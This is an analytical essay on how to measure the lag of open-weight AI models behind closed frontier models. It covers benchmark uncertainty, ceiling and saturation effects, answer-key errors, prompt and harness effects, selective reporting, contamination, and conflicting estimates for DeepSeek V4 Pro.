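By score alone, Kimi had passed only GPT-5, so it was five months behind. If the 5% rule means Kimi also matched GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored less than 3 points higher, Kimi was less than two and a half months behind.

The intervals in the table make the uncertainty look larger than it is. If the closed models' scores were exact and Kimi's true score could be anywhere in its interval, its lag at release could be anywhere from zero to more than eight months. But much of the error is common to all the models, because a change in the estimated difficulty of one benchmark moves many scores in the same direction. Epoch compared the models within each version of the index, so these common errors largely canceled out. This is probably much of the reason the interval for the average gap is only 4 points wide, while those for single models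 are about 11. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally capable.

### Why four months is probably too short

The 5% rule treats a follower as equal to any leader that hasn't been shown to be better. The less data there is, the harder it is to show a difference, and the shorter the estimated lag. With very few benchmark scores, every follower would appear to have caught up.

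The rule is meant to stop tiny score differences from counting against a follower. In Epoch's table, GLM-5.1 has 149.94 points and GPT-5 has 150.00, and it would be odd to say that GLM-5.1 hadn't reached GPT-5's level because of that gap. But the rule allows only for errors that made the follower look too weak. The follower's score is just as likely to be too high, and a rule that required the follower to win in 95% of the versions would give a lag longer than six months. Six months is therefore the better central estimate, and four months is close to the lower end of a range.

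The gap of 8 points equals six to seven months at the frontier's usual speed. Lee's score for GPT-6 Astra implies that the frontier gained about 1.2 points a month after GPT-5, so the interval from 7 to 11 points equals roughly six to nine months.

### Whether the lag has grown since October 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months, which it rounded to three in its headline, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch described the May gap as slightly larger, but the May averages of four months and 8 points are well inside the October intervals, so the difference could easily be noise.

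They also measure slightly different things. The October estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged over score levels instead of days. Averaging over days tends to give a longer lag, even if nothing else has changed, because a lag grows every day until the follower's next release. The October estimate used a similar rule for catching up, and counted DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having matched GPT-4, with 126.

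New data can also change the estimate of a past lag. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was 10.4 points behind GPT-5 in Epoch's October table and 7.8 behind in its table of the following May. The 2.6-point revision equals about two months of progress at the frontier. Epoch had warned in October that it didn't yet have enough results for some of the newest open-weight models. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had no score then but later received 145.8 points, 3.6 more than DeepSeek-R1, so the gap in October was probably smaller than the table showed.

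The lag may still have changed. The October interval is so wide that the lag could have doubled and the two estimates would still be consistent. But October's 3.5 months is not comparable with May's six months, which came from the stricter rule.

### Lucky first models and sparse releases

The first model to reach a level often gets there partly by luck. Suppose four closed models are equally capable, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. If scores rise by 1 point a month, a single open-weight model that has to match that score will appear about two months further behind than it is.

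This error shrinks if each test has more questions, but averaging the lags from more tests doesn't remove it, because it pushes every lag in the same direction. It favors whichever group has more models in the comparison. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so the measured lags between the two groups are probably somewhat too long. Estimating ability from many benchmarks at once reduces the problem, since a model is unlikely to be lucky on all of them.

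Even if every score were exact, the estimated lag would still jump because of the gaps between releases. In the table for Kimi K2.6, any score between 150.0 and 153.4 gives a lag of 153 days, while a score just above 154.2 gives a lag of 74 days.

### Prompts and hosting

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three sets of competition mathematics, where it scored between 95.5% and 98.6%. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. That difference is several times the standard errors of GLM-5.2's scores, which measure chance variation and were between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

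*Brittlebench* (2026) tested this more widely by rewording the questions in public benchmarks without changing their meaning. The rewording changed models' scores and ranking, including those of large models and models that reason before they answer.

The usual formula misses this kind of error, and the problem gets worse with more questions. Suppose the choice of prompt typically moves a model's score by 3 points. With 200 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the true error is √(2.1² + 3²) = 3.7. With 20,000 questions, the formula gives 0.2, but the true error is still 3.0. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in Chatbot Arena data when an AI model judged the answers. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew.

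*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes Messing as finding that standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small. A reported error of three months would then actually be five to seven and a half months. Tests scored against an answer key have no error from a judge, so their standard errors should be less understated. Messing recommends spending some of the budget on varying the prompts and judges instead of adding questions. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, this roughly halved the error at the same cost.

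A faulty host can also make an open-weight model look weaker than it is, so CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It used a version with less precise numbers because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. To check for mistakes, CAISI made sure it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. This check would reveal a serious fault, but a loss of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed because GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2 points.

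### Budgets and agent software

When a model works as an agent, testers also have to decide how long it may work. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens for each PortBench task and 500,000 for each SWE-Bench Verified task, with text the model reads counting less than text it writes. Equal token limits put a model at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to reach the same result. If the limit were in dollars, a follower whose tokens cost a tenth as much could use ten times as many, and might score closer to the leader without either model having changed.

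In its capability tests, CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that the models wouldn't refuse tasks. This is reasonable for measuring what the models can do, but the public can't use those versions.

The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard software, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

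The amount of reasoning that testers allow affects scores much more with the standard software than with the adapted software. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the low reasoning setting and 62.7% on the maximum one with the standard software, but at least 96.7% on every setting with the adapted software.

Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with adapted software. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard software, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore leads by about 9 points with the standard software, while adapting the software adds about 30 points to OpenAI's score. OpenAI's best score with the standard software rose by 7.6 points in the roughly two months between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor. At that rate, Anthropic's lead equals a little over two months of progress, and the change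 of software equals about eight.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score is right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup with no company-specific settings makes the comparison fair.

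Comparing models requires a common setup, but that setup isn't neutral if one company has trained its models to rely on features it leaves out. Comparing OpenAI's score in the adapted setup with Anthropic's in the standard one would be worse, because it would credit OpenAI's model with the software's benefit. Anthropic's models may also gain a lot from better software. Strands Agents, which makes such software, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company has an interest in that result, and the gain of 70 points is nearly twice the 37 points that ARC Prize measured for GPT-6 Astra.

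ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. The standard setup is more useful for comparing the models themselves, and the adapted one for finding out what a company's customers can do with them. If both companies' models reach almost 100% with good software, the lead that the standard setup shows may not matter much to those customers.

### What testers would need to publish

Testers already have data that could settle most disputes over two or three months of lag. Wang asks them to release every model's result on every question, ideally from several attempts. Anyone could then compare a follower's new model with the leaders' old ones question by question, even after the leaders have withdrawn them. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of independent groups they form, and the standard error of each difference between models' scores.

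An estimated lag also needs an uncertainty interval in months. Epoch could use its bootstrap to produce one by finding the lag in each version of the index and reporting the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. Unlike dividing an error in points by the speed of progress, this method would account for the jumps between releases. Publishing the lag under both the 5% rule and the stricter one, as Epoch did in May, at least shows how much the estimate depends on the rule.

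To account for the effect of prompts and software, testers would have to run the important comparisons in more than one setup and publish the token limits and the host. This costs more, but it matters most for the few models that determine the lag. For GLM-5.2's lag, those are GLM-5.2 itself and the closed models released between December 2025 and March 2026. If question-level results for these models on both yaroslavvb's and CAISI's tests gave intervals that included both 3.4 and six months, the two estimates would not conflict. If each group's tests instead gave a narrow interval around its own figure, the difference would have to come from the choice of tests or the way each group ran them.

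## What happens when a benchmark is nearly solved

Even when every score is exact, the gap between developers can shrink because the leaders have few points left to gain on a test, so any capable follower ends up close behind them. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind the best American ones in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. The score gap alone doesn't show whether this happened or the Chinese developers caught up.

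On 1 September 2026, the top three models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, scored 90.5%, 89.8% and 89.5%. Two were from Anthropic and one was from Google. The testing firm Vals AI says it no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated (*LiveCodeBench*, 2026). A follower that could reach 90% next spring won't appear in the firm's table, so nobody can use the table to measure that follower's lag.

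### The same advantage at different scores

A leader with 99% and a follower with 97% look almost level, but the follower fails three times as often. The leader's odds of success are 99 to 1 and the follower's are about 32 to 1. Here is the same threefold difference in odds at other scores:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
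| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 2% |

As scores approach 100%, the gap between two developers can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up, which is called the ceiling effect. For example, suppose the leader's score rises from 50% to 99% while the follower's rises from 25% to about 97%. The gap falls from 25 points to 2, but both have improved equally fast in terms of odds, and the odds ratio between them is still three.

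Measuring the lag in time instead of the gap in scores helps only partly. Near the top of the scale, the leader's successive models have similar scores, so a small error can change the lag by months. Suppose a leader's models score 97% in January, 98% in April, 98.5% in July and 99% in October, and a follower scores 98% in October. The lag is six months. It would be nine months if the follower had scored one point lower, and zero if it had scored one point higher. An error of one point is common on a test of 400 questions.

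In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

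That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the best model on such a test scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%, the index is 0.92, which they call very high saturation. If all 400 questions are counted, the index is 0.18, which they call low. The two calculations rank the benchmarks by saturation in nearly the same order, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category.

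The index also can't show whether followers have caught up. It uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so five equally good models produce a high value whether they all score 40% or 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie far below the maximum score "stagnation", and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

### Wrong answers in the key

Even a perfect model often can't score 100% on a benchmark, because some of the official answers are wrong or some questions make no sense. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model had supposedly got wrong. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were flawed, and the best models were scoring about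 95% on it. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

Flawed questions also distort comparisons based on odds. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong and both models lose those points, a leader that solves 99% of the sound questions scores 94.1%, and a follower that solves 97% of them scores 92.2%. The odds ratio drops from 3 to 1.35. A tester who knows that the highest achievable score is 95% can measure the odds against that maximum and recover the ratio of 3, but one who thinks the maximum is 96% gets a ratio of 2.

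When two models differ on only a handful of questions, one could lead because it reproduces mistakes in the answer key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten standard machine learning test sets. On the mislabeled items, higher-capacity models scored higher than simpler ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. Slightly more labeling errors would have been enough to rank the worse model first.

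Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the bad questions and then counted errors instead of reporting accuracy. Even on the cleaned tests, for most tasks no model of early 2025 got every question right, so a score at the old ceiling didn't mean that a model had mastered the task. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, and most models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, couldn't work out whether the pen or the coffee "got full of ink".

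### Near zero on a new test

New, hard tests distort a lead in the opposite direction, making it look larger. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of how well agents do tax work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Kimi K3 passed none. Using the same calculation that gave Bloomberg Intelligence its 3%, DeepSeek was 89% behind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% and was 56% behind, although it narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Comparing odds doesn't give a usable figure for Kimi K3, because its odds are zero and the leader's advantage is therefore infinite.

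One likely cause of such low scores is the pass mark, since an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Imagine a job with 20 criteria, of which an agent must meet 19, and an agent with the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |

A follower that goes from meeting 70% of the criteria to meeting 80% has made as much progress as one that goes from 80% to 90%, but its pass rate can still be very low. When the pass rate then rises sharply, people who watch only that measure will think the follower made a sudden breakthrough. The leaders' scores can rise just as abruptly, as OpenAI's did on the ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek's 1.2% pass rate in tax work could therefore reflect work that is mostly right or mostly wrong. The average share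 of criteria that each agent met would help to distinguish the two.

### What Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages measure

The earlier figure in Bloomberg Intelligence's series was 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The article mentions the ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and several other skills, but gives no scores. China Daily doesn't name the test behind October's 3%.

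凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, gives October LiveBench scores of 81.1 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of Anthropic's score. June's 6% was very probably calculated the same way, because it comes from the same analyst, Robert Lea, and both series include the 9% for May.

So the 3% compares one model from each country on one test. It doesn't mean that Chinese models are 97% as capable, or that they will catch up after 3% more progress. On the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6), and nothing in the data makes 3% a better description than 14%. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

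The lead could also be partly chance. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 18 tasks, each designed to have 40 to 100 questions. If it had 1,000 questions in total, the 95% interval for a lead near these scores would be about 2.4 points either way, even if the models were compared question by question. The true gap could then be from zero to nearly 6%.

The ceiling explains about a third of the fall from 15% to 3%, if the 15% gap dates from the start of 2026 and we treat the whole benchmark as a single test. Claude Opus 4.5 led LiveBench at that time with 76.2 points, according to AIgazine. A 15% gap would put the best Chinese model at about 65 points, and Claude's odds of answering a question correctly would be 1.74 times as high. Had that ratio stayed the same while the top score rose to 83.4, the gap would still have fallen to 11%. By October the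 odds ratio was only 1.17, so Chinese models probably did gain on LiveBench's kind of question, though by less than the percentages suggest.

The top score rose by 7.2 points in about nine months, or 0.8 points a month. By this rough measure, the 2.3-point gap equals a little under three months. That agrees with Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. But LiveBench changes its tasks, and Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that scores are directly comparable only within one release. If the newer tasks were harder, the frontier advanced faster than the scores show, and the lag was shorter.

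China Daily also cites Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the lead of the best American model. That figure is a percentage of an arena rating, so it does not confirm Bloomberg's 3%, and the two are close only by coincidence.

### Remedies that move the gap themselves

Expressing scores as the logarithm of the odds corrects for the ceiling effect in principle, but near the top the result depends on very few questions. On a test with 200 questions, a leader with 2 mistakes has about three times the odds of a correct answer as a follower with 6. One more mistake by the leader lowers the ratio to about 2, and one fewer raises it to about 6. The method also assumes that the maximum score is 100%, which errors in the answer key may make unreachable.

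Testers can instead replace questions as models learn to solve them. White and colleagues planned to change about a sixth of LiveBench at each update, starting with the oldest and currently easiest tasks, and loosely aimed for tasks on which the top models succeed 30 to 70% of the time. In that range, a given odds ratio produces a large gap in points. Suppose the leader and follower score 99% and 97% on the tasks being removed, and 50% and 25% on their replacements. The gap on the whole benchmark then grows by almost 4 points, even though the odds ratio is about three on both sets of tasks and neither model has gained on the other. That increase is larger than the whole lead Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October. Artificial Analysis' revision of its index that same month widened the gap between closed and open-weight models in a similar way.

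Selecting individual questions because a leading model fails them can shrink or even reverse its measured lead. Suppose the leader solves 800 of 1,000 candidate questions and a weaker follower solves 700, including 40 that the leader missed. A test made only of the leader's 200 failures gives the leader 0% and the follower 20%. The leader would get some right on another attempt, but the selection would still lower its score relative to the follower's. The lead measured by a new test can therefore depend on which model's failures the makers used to select the questions.

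In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to avoid tests that were too easy or too hard by judging the models of each period on benchmarks from that period. They divided the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Within each period, they set the best result to 100, scored every other model relative to it, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weights.

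| Period | First closed model | Opening gap to an open-weight model | Time until an open-weight model matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.8 points | until July 2024 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | 12.1 points | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | not stated | 4.8 months |

One paper concludes that the time needed to catch up halves with each period. Results from December 2024 show why separate periods are useful. On the first period's tests, DeepSeek-V3 nearly tied OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier, and those tests were too easy to show what it could do. Anyone who kept using them would have thought that open-weight models had reached the frontier.

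However, the opening gaps of 35.8 and 12.1 points are hard to compare, because a point is 1% of the best model's score in each period. If the leader scores 30% on a test and the follower 24%, they get 100 and 80 points. When a later model scores 60%, they drop to 50 and 40, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. The agent period isn't over, so its gaps will shrink further whenever a new model raises the best score.

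The time to catch up is more robust because it depends mainly on the order of the models, but it also depends on which model starts the period. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent period with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. An open-weight model took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time to catch up fell by only 29% from the previous period, rather than by roughly half. The follower also only has to match the first model of the period, which other leading models may have passed long before.

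Their choice of tests also matters. They say they relied on personal taste and popularity, and kept Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, despite its known problems because nothing similar could replace it. They also start a new period when a closed developer jumps ahead, so every period begins with open-weight models behind.

### Telling catching up from saturation

The most direct way to tell whether the follower is catching up would be to keep the questions fixed, correct the answer key and track the ratio of the leader's odds of answering correctly to the follower's. If both models are improving equally and nearing the maximum score, the gap in points shrinks but the odds ratio stays about the same. If the follower is catching up, the ratio falls too. This works best on questions that both models solve roughly 20% to 80% of the time, because a few mistakes change the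 ratio least in that range.

Scores for separate skills would also help interpret Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. When Claude Opus 4.5 led LiveBench with 76.2 points, it scored 63.3 in agentic coding and 94.5 in mathematics, so no rival could be more than 5.5 points ahead of it in mathematics. If Chinese models have since closed the gap in mathematics but not in agentic coding, saturation is the more likely explanation. If they have closed it in agentic coding as well, they have caught up in a skill where the leaders still had plenty of room to extend their lead.

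Testers could also write harder questions of the same kind, choosing them by how long people take to answer them, without looking at any model's answers. If two models that tied on the old test both score around 50% on the new one, within a few points of each other, their tie was real. If the leader scores 50% and the follower 25%, the leader's odds of answering correctly are three times the follower's, a gap the old test didn't show.

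## Self-reported scores, chosen benchmarks and leaked questions

The first scores for a new model usually come from its developer, which runs the tests and chooses which benchmark results to publish. People disagree about how much of a follower's apparent closeness to the frontier comes from this practice. The best-documented case is DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), which was 2.2 months behind the best closed models according to yaroslavvb, 3 to 6 months according to DeepSeek, and about 8 months according to CAISI.

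The shortest estimate uses scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on every model. DeepSeek may have been too generous to its own model, but that wouldn't explain this estimate, so the choice of tests must matter as well as who runs them.

### Selection, tuning and contamination

A follower can look closer to the leader than it is by publishing only its best results, even if every published score is correct. Suppose its lags on 40 benchmarks follow a bell curve with an average of six months and a standard deviation of three months, so that about two thirds of them lie between three and nine months. If the follower publishes only its scores on the 20 benchmarks where its lag is shortest, its average lag on those benchmarks is about 3.6 months.

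Another way is tuning, or training a model on the kinds of task that known benchmarks contain. Training on thousands of competition problems makes a model better at new competition problems, but not necessarily at office work. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market that makes tuning easier, in which the leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments and followers, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories can currently keep up on any benchmark that such an environment can imitate.

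Contamination is more direct, because the training data contain the benchmark's own questions or answers. If a model has memorized a share c of the questions and would solve a share s of the rest by skill, then:

measured score = c + (1 − c) × s

Leaked questions make a follower look much closer to the leader only if the follower has memorized more of them. Suppose the leader would solve 80% of a benchmark's questions by skill and the follower 70%. If both have memorized a tenth of the questions, they score 82% and 73%, and the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9. If the follower has memorized a fifth and the leader none, the follower scores 76% and the gap falls to 4 points. If the leader has memorized a tenth and the follower none, the gap grows to 12 points.

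Further tests can help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause of the apparent closeness | An outsider repeats the same tests | New questions of the same kind | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Follower stays close | Follower stays close | Follower falls back |
| Tuning | Follower stays close | Follower stays close | Follower falls back |
| Contamination | Follower stays close | Follower falls back | Follower falls back |

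Outsiders can hardly tell selective reporting from tuning, because in both cases the follower's model is strong on some kinds of task and weak on others. Both matter less than contamination to a buyer whose work resembles the benchmark, because the model really can do that kind of work.

### What DeepSeek claimed

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates a lag of 3 to 6 months, but only on reasoning benchmarks. V4 Pro did better on these than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out a little over four and five months earlier, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Looking up the first closed model that V4 Pro failed to beat, Gemini 3.1 Pro of February 2026, and counting from its release would give a lag of two months, so DeepSeek's estimate puts V4 Pro further behind than its scores suggest.

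Other readers of the same report have estimated different lags. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the scores as putting it level with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were roughly half a year old.

DeepSeek's main comparison has 21 tests with scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro is ahead on 8 and behind on 13. The tests cover knowledge, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and work with tools. But they don't include hacking challenges or the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI found V4 Pro far behind on both.

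Scores also depend on how the test is run. On the repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. Both used the same benchmark, so neither selection nor contamination can explain why CAISI found a larger gap. DeepSeek let V4 Pro take up to 500 steps per task, while CAISI set a token budget, which may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus's. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since V4 Pro's score in CAISI's test has a standard error of 2.8 points. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 90.4% for V4 Pro and DeepSeek reports 90.1%, so DeepSeek's scores don't seem to be inflated in general.

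DeepSeek's least flattering programming result comes from its own test, built from its engineers' daily work. It collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 engineers and kept 30. V4 Pro solved 20 of them (67%) and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 (70%). Opus 4.5 had come out five months before V4 Pro, so a look-up on this test gives a lag of five months, compared with two on the reasoning benchmarks. Thirty tasks are far too few to separate two models that differ by one task, but the result fits the idea that public benchmarks make V4 Pro look closer to the leading models than it is.

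### What CAISI measured

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, and says it committed to the suite in advance rather than selecting benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine are held out: CAISI's own PortBench and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps those puzzles "semi-private", which means a few outside parties may have seen them.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
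|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
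| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Estimated ability | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 Pro is within 3 points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three tests. On both held-out benchmarks, it is more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5.

CAISI also published a chart comparing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with some that DeepSeek's report omits. V4 Pro does worse on the second group, but that group contains only tests on which it lags. Seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks are missing from DeepSeek's report, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. So DeepSeek's selection left out V4 Pro's worst results, but many of the omitted tests would also have made its lag look small.

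### From 460 points to 14 times the odds

CAISI estimates the abilities in the last row of the table by fitting an item response model to results on individual questions. Epoch estimates a separate slope for each benchmark in its index, but CAISI gives every question the same slope. A given gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, regardless of difficulty. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts scores well. When fitting the model, CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

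On CAISI's scale, as on Arena's, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a question that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. Opus 4.6, with 999 points, would solve it 76% of the time.

GPT-5.5's advantage looks smaller in the total scores. Its odds are 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench and about 5 times on the hacking challenges. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, including 30 that both models always solve and 30 that both always fail. On the other 40, V4 Pro has a 50% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. V4 Pro then scores 50 in total and GPT-5.5 scores 67. GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's on each of those 40 questions, but only twice V4 Pro's on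 the whole test.

CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the frontier gained 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. The 95% interval for V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points, or about half a month of progress, so the chance variation CAISI measures can't explain the difference between the estimates of 8 months and 2.2 months. But the interval doesn't include how much the score would change if CAISI had chosen benchmarks other than these nine.

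### How much depends on three tests

When all questions have the same slope and all models get the same questions, a model's estimated ability depends only on its weighted share of correct answers. A plain average of the domain scores therefore shows roughly where a lead comes from. GPT-5.5 averages 83% over the five domains and V4 Pro 63%, a gap of 20 points. The hacking challenges contribute 39% of that gap, ARC-AGI-2 33%, PortBench 17%, and the three mathematics tests together 2%.

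Leaving out these three tests changes the picture completely:

| Tests included | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Without hacking | 86% | 77% | 71% |
| Without the two held-out tests | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| Without hacking or held-out tests | 89% | 85% | 84% |

On the six remaining tests, V4 Pro is almost level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. That lag is close to what DeepSeek's own scores suggest and to yaroslavvb's 2.2 months. CAISI's data can produce both the short lag and the long one, and most of the dispute is about whether tests of hacking, porting software and abstract puzzles should count.

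Secret questions can't fully explain V4 Pro's weak results, because CTF-Archive is public and has the largest gap. V4 Pro also keeps up mostly on tests that the leaders have nearly solved. All four models in CAISI's comparison score at least 87% on GPQA Diamond and at least 90% in mathematics, so those tests would show only a small gap even if V4 Pro were much weaker.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

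CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which is not a neutral party. In September 2025, when NIST announced an earlier CAISI report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and promised to ensure continued American leadership.

To guard against bias in this evaluation, CAISI fixed the benchmark suite in advance, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and confirmed that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. Some of its findings also favor DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

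A suite can still favor one side if its makers know in advance where the other side is weak. In November 2025, CAISI had tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The two models were almost equal on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A security body has good reasons to test hacking, whatever the result, but DeepSeek could equally well argue for tests of Chinese writing, which CAISI's suite lacks. In DeepSeek's own comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4 Pro won 63% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34%.

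Giving each domain equal weight also gives a few tests a lot of influence. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test in its domain, so it counts for a fifth of the total, three times as much as each mathematics test. CAISI's rule is simple, and it keeps the result from depending on how many similar mathematics tests are in the suite, but it doesn't justify counting abstract puzzles as much as all of software engineering.

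The hacking domain also has only one test. CAISI ran V4 Pro on a sample of the test's 285 challenges, then used the item response model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set. An error in that estimate could matter, since this test contributes more than any other to GPT-5.5's lead. But even if V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6's 46%, its average over the five domains would have risen only from 63% to 66%, still below Opus 4.6's 71%.

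A second government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has found V4 Pro weak at hacking. The institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), reports that V4 Pro got less far in a simulated attack on a company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in hacking.

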